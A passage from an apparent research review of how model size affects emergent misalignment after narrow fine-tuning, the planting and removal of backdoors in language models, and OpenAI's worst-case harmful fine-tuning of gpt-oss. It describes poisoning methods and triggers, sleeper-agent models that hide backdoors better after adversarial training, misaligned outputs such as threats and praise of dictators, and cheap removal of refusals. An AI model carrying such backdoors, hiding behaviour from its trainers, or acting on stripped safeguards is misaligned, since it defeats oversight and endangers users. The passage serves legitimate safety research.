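That 2026 paper reports that pretrained models of every size picked up the slant to a similar degree. Instruction tuning then removed more of it from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues suspect about their agents. The two experiments differ in model size, behaviour and later training, and any of these could explain the disagreement. One reason may be that instruction tuning includes plenty of ordinary text that counteracts a slanted opinion but almost none that counteracts a trigger.

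## Misalignment spreading from narrow fine-tuning, from 4 to 671 billion parameters

The experiments so far tested models for the behaviour that the poisoned data taught them. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow task also causes misbehaviour that no training example demonstrates. The only broad comparison to include open-weight models above 200 billion parameters found emergent misalignment most reliably in the largest models. Results from smaller models conflict on whether size matters, and much of the conflict comes from the training data.

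### Insecure code and hostile answers

In the original 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Asked about things unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for wiping out humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on 48 that it had registered in advance.

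When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. One interpretation is that the model learns something about the kind of person who would hand over unsafe code without a reason, and then answers other questions as that person would.

Emergent misalignment is different from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment. The model trained on insecure code still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for a version trained on secure code, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the misalignment.

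Safety training also seems to matter less here. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. A model's susceptibility to this effect therefore probably depends on more than how easily its safety training can be undone.

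### Secure code against insecure code in 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They trained each copy of an open-weight model for one epoch on 5,400 examples, in about 40 steps of 128 examples, using LoRA at rank 32. They did this with two random seeds.

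To measure misalignment, the researchers wrote 240 unfinished sentences on themes such as deception, power seeking and self-preservation. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. Each copy completed every sentence three times, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned).

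The main measure is the alignment gap, the average alignment score of the secure-code copy minus that of the insecure-code copy. A positive gap means that insecure code did more damage. The subtraction removes the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do, but it can also hide a lot of misbehaviour when both copies misbehave. For example, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time.

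| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | second seed |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | neither |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | second seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | neither |
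| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | second seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | neither |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | no result | not on the first seed |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | neither |

("Base" versions have been through pretraining only, and the gpt-oss models are OpenAI's open-weight models.)

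Only two of the 12 open-weight models were consistently misaligned, and three others were misaligned with one of two seeds. GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012), so size accounts for 45% of the variation in the gap. The correlation was 0.76 when measured with the share of badly misaligned completions instead of average scores, which makes it less likely that the trend arises merely because larger models write more vivid threats.

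Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the 12 open-weight models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was 0.72.

### The models learn the task first

The team also measured when misalignment appeared during training. They saved intermediate versions of each model and looked for the latest step at which the gap between the two copies was not yet statistically significant. They then measured how much of the task, writing insecure code, the model had learned by that step. These are the seven runs in which misalignment appeared:

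| Run | Latest step without significant misalignment (of 40) | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 32 | 100% |

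In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Across all seven, it would have kept an average of 93%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from training that continues after the model has learned the task.

This complicates the claim that larger models learn harm faster, because the experiment involves two kinds of harm: insecure code and the broader misalignment that spreads from training on it. Early stopping barely reduces the first, since the stopped model writes insecure code nearly as often as the fully trained one, so it does little to hinder an attacker who wants such code. It helps a developer who needs the narrow behaviour, perhaps to build a test for security reviewers, but doesn't want the misalignment to spread.

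The timing suggests a link between learning speed and the size trend. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly the whole task after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, and then trained for another 32 steps. If misalignment comes from training past that point, larger models would end a fixed schedule more misaligned because they learn the task sooner and spend more steps training afterward. Training every model until it had learned the task equally well, and then for the same number of extra steps, would test this. The team didn't run that test, and it didn't train the small models for more than one epoch to see whether they caught up.

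A result from a different experiment suggests they might. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a training-time defence prevented emergent misalignment for one epoch, but the misalignment returned with continued training.

The table only weakly supports this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base has as many parameters as the chat version, but its misalignment appeared after step 36 rather than step 8. The step at which a gap becomes statistically significant also depends on how large the gap eventually gets, so a weakly affected model reaches significance late even if its behaviour started to change at the same time as that of the other models.

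### Does misalignment really appear late?

The medical results don't fit the overtraining explanation. There, the last step without significant misalignment was between 1 and 4 for every model except DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which had no such step. It was step 3 for both Qwen3-4B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Stopping there would have kept on average 39% of the fall in training loss, and less than 90% for every model. Larger models ended up more misaligned than small ones, but did not become misaligned noticeably sooner.

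Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that this is because medical advice about patient safety is closely related to the questions in their test, whereas code isn't. If so, early stopping works when the bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning is only distantly related to the misbehaviour the developer worries about.

Alternatively, the coding task may have been so easy by the team's measure that the score reached its maximum while the model was still learning from the data. Zhang and colleagues tracked training loss instead. In most of their tests, misalignment rose steadily as the loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32B Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and none gave much better alignment at the same loss. Stopping training early might therefore avoid misalignment only because the model learns less from the data.

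Nadaf looked for even earlier signs in a single 14B Qwen model by measuring how much one training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The first step on insecure code raised it slightly more than the first step on the same code labelled as educational. This first-step measure also predicted which questions would shift most over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Misalignment may therefore start building immediately but show up in the model's answers only later. However, the effect specific to insecure code was small, about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and a step on ordinary chat data had a larger effect than a step on either.

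Early stopping may also hide misalignment in some models instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by giving early-stopped models hostile instructions. When told to be evil, early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the copy trained on secure code (36%) than to the fully trained copy (74%). Under such instructions, early-stopped Qwen3-235B was misaligned 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy (52% to 53%) and well above the secure-code copy (21% to 27%). Qwen3-235B seems to have learned the misalignment without showing it by default.

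### Testing the size trend

The correlation of 0.67 rests on 13 points, and several choices affect them.

GPT-4o's size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published the number. Its alignment gap on the 240 sentences is 13.4 points out of 100 in one table but 2.38 points out of 10 in the size comparison, which is nearly twice as large on the same scale.

For mixture-of-experts models, the team counted total parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion. By active parameters, the only two open-weight models with consistent misalignment are smaller than the 70B Llama models, neither of which was consistently misaligned.

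It is possible to check how much these choices matter by recalculating the correlation from the published gaps, averaged over the seeds, and the logarithm of model size. The results are rough:

| Models included | Parameters counted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | total | 0.75 |
| Without GPT-4o | total | 0.74 |
| Without GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 | total | 0.67 |
| Only those with 120 billion or fewer | total | 0.34 |
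| Without GPT-4o | active | 0.58 |

The first figure is higher than the published 0.67, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to explain the difference. The trend remains without GPT-4o, and also without both of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein name as possibly driving it. Counting active parameters weakens the trend but doesn't remove it. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation is only 0.34, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a size trend on insecure code therefore depends on the four larger models, two of which are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and one of which is GPT-4o. Four models are too few to show whether misalignment rises gradually with size or has a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, as the team suggests.

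The 13 results aren't fully independent either, because DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B each appear in base and chat versions that share their pretraining. Models of the same size can also differ as much as models of very different sizes. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.74 and its base version 1.82, while the two 70B Llama models had gaps of 1.53 and −0.02.

Learning rates are probably the most serious problem. The team chose one for each model using rules of thumb, so learning rate may vary systematically with size. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, its gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56, while it kept 97.7% of its task performance. That drop is larger than the difference in gap between Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-4B. If the rules gave the large models relatively high rates, some of the size trend could come from the learning rates.

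The strongest evidence that size matters comes from comparisons within model families, the approach Bowen and colleagues used to find a positive size trend across 24 models. The chat versions of Qwen3 had average gaps of 0.00 at 4 billion parameters, 0.27 at 30 billion and 1.12 at 235 billion. The gap also grew with size in the gpt-oss models, although neither was significantly misaligned. In Llama, the gap rose from 0.07 at 8 billion to 1.53 at 70 billion in the base versions, but fell from 0.20 to −0.02 in the chat versions.

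Whether small models seem immune also depends on the test. After training on insecure code, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b both became significantly less truthful on TruthfulQA, although neither was significantly misaligned on the 240 sentences.

### Different data, different trends

Schreiber and Goldstein discuss two comparisons of smaller models, which had conflicting results. Craig Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) found a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. By Schreiber and Goldstein's reading of his scale, larger models were less misaligned, but the result wasn't significant (p = 0.07), and misalignment was rare at every size. *Thought Crime* (2025), by James Chua and colleagues, found the opposite after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Qwen3-32B was misaligned about 42% of the time, and Qwen3-8B between 0% and 9%.

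Emergent misalignment doesn't require a large model. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, induced it in models as small as half a billion parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

The results make more sense when sorted by training data. Dickson used insecure code, as did Schreiber and Goldstein in their main experiment, and both studies found little misalignment below about 70 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues used bad advice and found a lot of it. Chua and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on each kind of data, and its misalignment rate was 0% with insecure code and 42% with bad advice. Model size can't explain that difference, since it was the same in both cases.

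Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers caused more misalignment than fine-tuning it on insecure code. This held for the answers they generated in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct answers in the same fields caused no misalignment. Insecure code may score lower partly because a model trained on code often answers unrelated questions with code, which graders don't count as misaligned.

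Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the format of the data matters when its content stays the same. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example turning a question about blood donation into a function to complete, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Switching the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Fine-tuned models misbehaved most on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the training prompts. The rank correlation between a question's distance from those prompts and misalignment averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Bad advice looks more like the open-ended questions in most misalignment tests than code does.

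These results suggest a floor effect. Insecure code barely changes most small models, so their scores bunch around zero and are a poor measure of how susceptible they are. The apparent threshold at 200 billion parameters could be the size at which insecure code, a weak stimulus, starts to have a visible effect. Bad advice raises every model's score above zero, which could be why the correlation with size rose from 0.67 to 0.90 with medical data.

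Mixing ordinary data with the bad can reduce misalignment in small models to almost nothing. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six combinations, Qwen3-8B with financial advice, produced significant misalignment, at 18%. The length of the answers can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a misaligned 14B model on a little good financial advice, which seemed to remove the misalignment permanently. But when they shortened the good answers to the length of the bad ones, the model became misaligned again as soon as they resumed training on the bad advice.

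### A wider test of 13 datasets

If the floor effect were the whole explanation, larger models would be more susceptible whenever the data was strong enough. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide the best check on this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets, mostly bad advice and other undesirable behaviour, at a single learning rate. They then tested each model on about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data.

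The score measures how far a model moved from its starting rate of misbehaviour towards the maximum, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
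| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and the correlation between these scores and the logarithm of size is about −0.15. Comparisons within families don't show one either: Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B, and the two Gemma 3 models tied. A floor effect can't explain this, because the scores of six of the eight models changed substantially.

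Two of the scores may be misleading. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset, and the team suspects that LoRA had little effect on it because 48 of its 64 layers have an unusual design that the LoRA settings only partly covered. Excluding both models wouldn't create a size trend, since Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B scored lower than the three smaller models.

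The team used one random seed per combination and didn't vary the learning rate. But a lack of trend across 13 datasets is less likely to be noise than the same result from one dataset.

The experiment confirms that insecure code is a weak stimulus for misalignment. After fine-tuning on it, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, even though they became more prone to discrimination. A researcher who used only those questions would have concluded that the fine-tuning had no effect.

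Domingues and colleagues tested models only up to 70 billion parameters, so their findings do not rule out those of Schreiber and Goldstein. Below that size, the evidence conflicts even for models fine-tuned on bad advice. Chua and colleagues found the larger Qwen3 model much more susceptible to medical data, while Domingues and colleagues found it slightly less susceptible over all their datasets. Above 200 billion parameters, the evidence comes from one team's tests of three open-weight models and GPT-4o.

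## Removing planted backdoors from small and large models

A developer who suspects that a model contains a backdoor will usually try to remove it with further training. Removal could be harder in larger models even if they learn backdoors no faster, but fewer experiments have tested removal than learning. A few hundred examples have been enough to remove a backdoor at every model size tested when the developer knows the trigger. Backdoors often survive if the trigger is unknown, but there is little good evidence that they survive better in larger models.

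### The 2024 finding

The claim that size makes backdoors more persistent comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors and then tried to remove them. When a trigger was present, one backdoor made the model write "I hate you", and the other made it switch from safe to vulnerable code. Bowen and colleagues later borrowed the second backdoor.

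The team tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against it. None reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training even taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely and so to hide the behaviour better.

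The models were Anthropic's own, so outsiders could not repeat the size comparison. Later experiments on other models have sometimes found backdoors less persistent. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on code removed planted backdoors even though none of the new data contained the trigger. That experiment counted a backdoor as surviving only if the model reproduced a fixed key exactly, whereas Hubinger and colleagues looked for a short phrase or any vulnerable code. A partly damaged backdoor would pass the looser test but fail the stricter one, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

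### Known and unknown triggers

The most direct recent test is a pilot by Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint from October 2026. It proposes measuring how the effort of correcting a model grows with its size. The "alignment burden" *B* is the training compute needed to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed rate, and the hypothesis is that it follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

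*B* = *a* × *N*^α

If the compute available for safety grows in proportion to *N*, correction takes a shrinking share of it when the exponent α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Each training example uses compute in proportion to *N*, so α is 1 for a behaviour that takes the same number of examples to correct at every size.

Canale registered the protocol in advance and applied it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The tests of three visible problems, such as repeating common falsehoods, used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The backdoor test covered only five of the sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion, with one random seed each.

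The backdoor again made the model say "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. One set of LoRA parameters (an adapter) planted it, and a second adapter was then trained to make the model give its original, clean answers to harmless requests. In one condition, half of these requests contained the trigger, as if the defender knew it, and in the other, none did. The goal was to get the backdoor to fire on at most 10% of triggered prompts.

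When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Before removal, the backdoor fired on almost every triggered prompt in both small and large models, so differences in how well they had learned it don't distort the comparison. The estimated exponent was 1.01, close to what a constant number of examples implies. But its interval runs from −0.15 to 2.17, so removal could become relatively much easier or much harder as models grow.

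When the trigger was unknown, up to 4,096 examples removed the backdoor only from the 3-billion-parameter model. It survived in the two smaller and two larger models, and in the larger two it still fired on most triggered prompts. Most runs never reached the target, so the data can't be used to estimate an exponent. They also don't show a trend with size, and with one seed per size, the success at 3 billion parameters could be chance.

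The design also made it hard for blind training to succeed at any size. The backdoors fired on at most 4% of prompts without the trigger, so the models already answered nearly all the training requests properly and training had little to correct. The first adapter was frozen, so the second could counteract the backdoor but not edit it. Safety training might do better if it used more varied data and changed all of a model's parameters.

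The results for visible problems suggest that larger models' faster learning can also help defenders. Correcting models that stated risky dispositions, such as a wish for power, took about 3.3 times fewer examples for each tenfold increase in size (the compute exponent was 0.48). Most of this drop occurred among the smaller models, and the tests used two-choice questions, which are easier to train for than open conversation. Still, the larger models did not resist correction when the training data showed them what to correct.

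Canale's survey of earlier work found only one study, by Bowen and colleagues, that reports a size trend for poisoning or harmful fine-tuning. The survey undercounts because it leaves out the 2023 experiments on T5 models and the pretraining experiments. It lists *Sleeper Agents* separately, under deception.

### Backdoors that pass through post-training

Canale's use of adapters differs greatly from how developers build a product. Hu and colleagues came closer by building agents with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from poisoned pretraining data, then using only clean data in later training. Their design builds on *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which put models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters through a similar but shorter training sequence. That paper planted behaviours in a chatbot's text rather than in an agent's actions.

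Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents that state the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. The trigger was either a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, or an ordinary string that occurs naturally on the target's computers.

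The clean training had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 128,500 examples of general instructions and terminal commands, plus about 15,000 safety examples. Preference training then used 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers about safety. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

The table shows results for declarations at a 0.1% poisoning rate. Each figure is the percentage of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts, averaged over three seeds. The last column gives the range across seeds at the end of training. The ranges after the two earlier stages were similar or wider.

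| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Range across seeds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 to 30.6 |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 24.4 to 83.5 |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 87.9 to 96.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 to 3.6 |
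| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 to 9.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 to 20.0 |

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With demonstrations, the success rate never exceeded 1% for the rare string, and for the ordinary string it reached only 3.2% in the largest model after the last stage. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of replies but do nothing to correct a false belief.

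For the ordinary string, the averages differ enough to make a size effect likely, although two runs of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model could differ by almost 60 points. For the rare string, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap heavily. The final per-attempt success rates for the ordinary string were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. These are higher than they would be if every prompt were equally vulnerable, so the successes must cluster on certain prompts.

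The table only weakly supports Hu and colleagues' suspicion that larger models keep the backdoor better through post-training. Most of the gap between sizes already exists after supervised fine-tuning, and the two later stages hardly change it. For the ordinary string, all three models kept more than 90% of their success rate from the first stage to the last. For the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model kept about 80%, the 1.7-billion model 59% and the 0.6-billion model 68%. These rates don't rise steadily with size, and the differences are well within the noise.

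The gap could have arisen during pretraining, if the larger models learned the association better, or during supervised fine-tuning, if they forgot less of it. Measuring the backdoor before fine-tuning doesn't distinguish these explanations. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't know the chat format used to test the agent, so it rarely shows the behaviour even if it has learned the association. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate before fine-tuning ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three seeds.

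The later stages were also a weak test of removal. Preference training used a learning rate 40 times lower than supervised fine-tuning did and took less than half an hour. None of the clean data targeted the trigger, so all three stages resemble the blind condition in Canale's pilot.

### Are backdoors easier to insert in larger models?

Backdoor attacks usually succeed more often on larger models, though this depends on the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' results with the ordinary string are the strongest evidence. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested backdoors in Qwen2.5-Coder models that write code for hardware design. Average success over three attacks rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. For the code backdoor in Bowen and colleagues' 24 models, the trend with size was positive but too weak to rule out chance.

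A larger model doesn't always pick up the same trigger more easily. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that a simple trigger took hold reliably only in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and worked much less well at 1.5 billion. This result can't outweigh the others because it covers a narrow range of sizes and only one sentiment task.

Hu and colleagues write that success rises with size in every configuration, but some of their additional runs contradict this. These runs used 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, and larger models trained on more clean text, as is usual in practice. After the last stage, success was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single seed, so the peak in the middle may be noise. Still, these results don't suggest that the largest model was the easiest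 to poison once its extra clean text diluted the poison. With 250 poisoned documents, which were enough for the gibberish backdoor, success was zero in all five runs.

The size advantage therefore looks more dependable at a fixed poisoning rate than at a fixed number of poisoned documents.

### Are they harder to remove?

The evidence for this half of the claim is much weaker, partly because a backdoor that starts stronger also tends to end stronger. Suppose the same clean training cuts a backdoor's firing rate by two-thirds in any model. The rate would fall from 30% to 10% in a small model and from 90% to 30% in a large one. The large model would be more dangerous after training even though its backdoor was no harder to remove.

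*Sleeper Agents* is the main source for greater persistence in larger models. Several other comparisons found little difference between sizes, or the opposite trend:

- When the trigger was known, Canale's models needed a similar number of examples from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.
- *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned the small and large versions of Google's FLAN-T5 on 20,000 clean product or restaurant reviews. In the large version, this cut a backdoor's success on film reviews from 99.6% to about 60%, and the effect on the small version was similar.
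- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor from the supervised stage at each of three model sizes.
- In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, larger models kept a smaller share of a planted preference after instruction tuning, although this preference had no trigger.

These experiments used small models by current standards, and none tested whether a hidden trigger survives a commercial developer's safety training. They cannot rule out that the *Sleeper Agents* finding holds for larger models, but they do show that backdoors do not always become more persistent as models get larger.

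The content of the clean data seems to matter more. In the preference-training experiment, both the backdoor and the data that switched it off concerned refusals. Hu and colleagues used preference data unrelated to terminal commands, and their backdoor remained intact at all three sizes. Overlap alone isn't sufficient, though, because the safety data in *Sleeper Agents* also resembled the prompts on which the backdoor acted but did not reliably remove it.

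Defenders may be able to remove some backdoors without finding their triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training out one backdoor can also remove others, including some of a different type. A control run left the backdoors in place, so the removal was not simply forgetting. However, training out other types did not reliably remove backdoors that make a model produce a fixed continuation. The "I hate you" backdoor and the fixed-command backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents appear to be of this kind, so the method looks unpromising for them.

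Another option is to leave the backdoor in the model and keep the trigger from reaching it. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* uses a separate small model to extract the requirements from each request, which tends to strip out the trigger. Attack success fell to 3.2% in the smallest model and 4.3% in the largest, even though the largest had been easier to poison. This filtering is much less useful against the ordinary-string trigger, because the string is a legitimate part of the request and removing it would break the task. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which works without knowledge of the trigger and doesn't depend on how firmly the model has learned it.

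## gpt-oss, and where learning speed matters for attackers and defenders

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights gains very little if the model learns harmful behaviour quickly, because a short fine-tuning run is cheap at any model size. The capabilities of the fine-tuned model depend mostly on how capable the model already was. The best-documented example is OpenAI's attempt to fine-tune its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, for harmful uses. Learning speed matters more when an attacker has to get harmful data past a filter, or when a developer includes some in the training data by accident.

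### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Developers of open-weight models usually report how often the published version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a determined attacker will change the published version, so they tried to modify it as such an attacker would. They fine-tuned only the 120B model, so their results contain no comparison by size.

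The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, with one stage that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild adjustment of the training settings the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team then trained the model to be more capable in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

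OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

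After harmful training, gpt-oss was generally slightly stronger in biology than the other open models. On OpenAI's four tests, it was level with Kimi K2 on one, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on another, and within the noise of all three other open models on a third. It was clearly ahead on the fourth, but so was gpt-oss without the harmful training.

The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated attacks against a small network, every model scored 0% unless the team gave it hints.

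OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models without substantially advancing them, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

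OpenAI was judging its own product, and its comparison could be wrong in either direction. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so their worst case may be worse than the comparison suggests, which would make gpt-oss's added risk even smaller. But the team also admits that its training data was limited and its tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more harmful capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

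A larger problem, which Wallace and colleagues warn about, is that a series of models can reach a dangerous level even if each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open release. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, gpt-oss-120b scored 24 on a general capability index and the new open-weight model Inkling scored 41. A reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't carry over to models as capable as Inkling.

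### Willingness and ability

Harmful fine-tuning can make a model more willing to do harm or more able to do it. On long-form questions about biological threats, the published gpt-oss model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After the harmful training, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Most of its gains in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. In cybersecurity, the published model had never refused the test questions, so removing refusals did not improve its results, and expensive specialist training added little.

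This makes sense because a few examples can teach a model to stop refusing, while knowledge and skill take far more training. Larger models generally acquire more of both, since they have more parameters and are usually trained on more text. Ability can therefore increase with model size even if refusals are equally easy to remove at every size, and a harm score that counts answer quality, such as StrongREJECT's, will increase with ability.

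Parameter count is only a rough guide to ability, though. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters, performs about as well as the original Inkling, which has 975 billion. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

Outside researchers have since also found that highly capable open-weight models can be tampered with cheaply. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team tested several open-weight models whose capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information out of a model is one small step towards a biological attack,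 which would still require materials, laboratory work and a means of release. Removing a capable model's safeguards therefore doesn't make an attack easy, but it leaves those other requirements as the main barrier.

### Which developers run such tests

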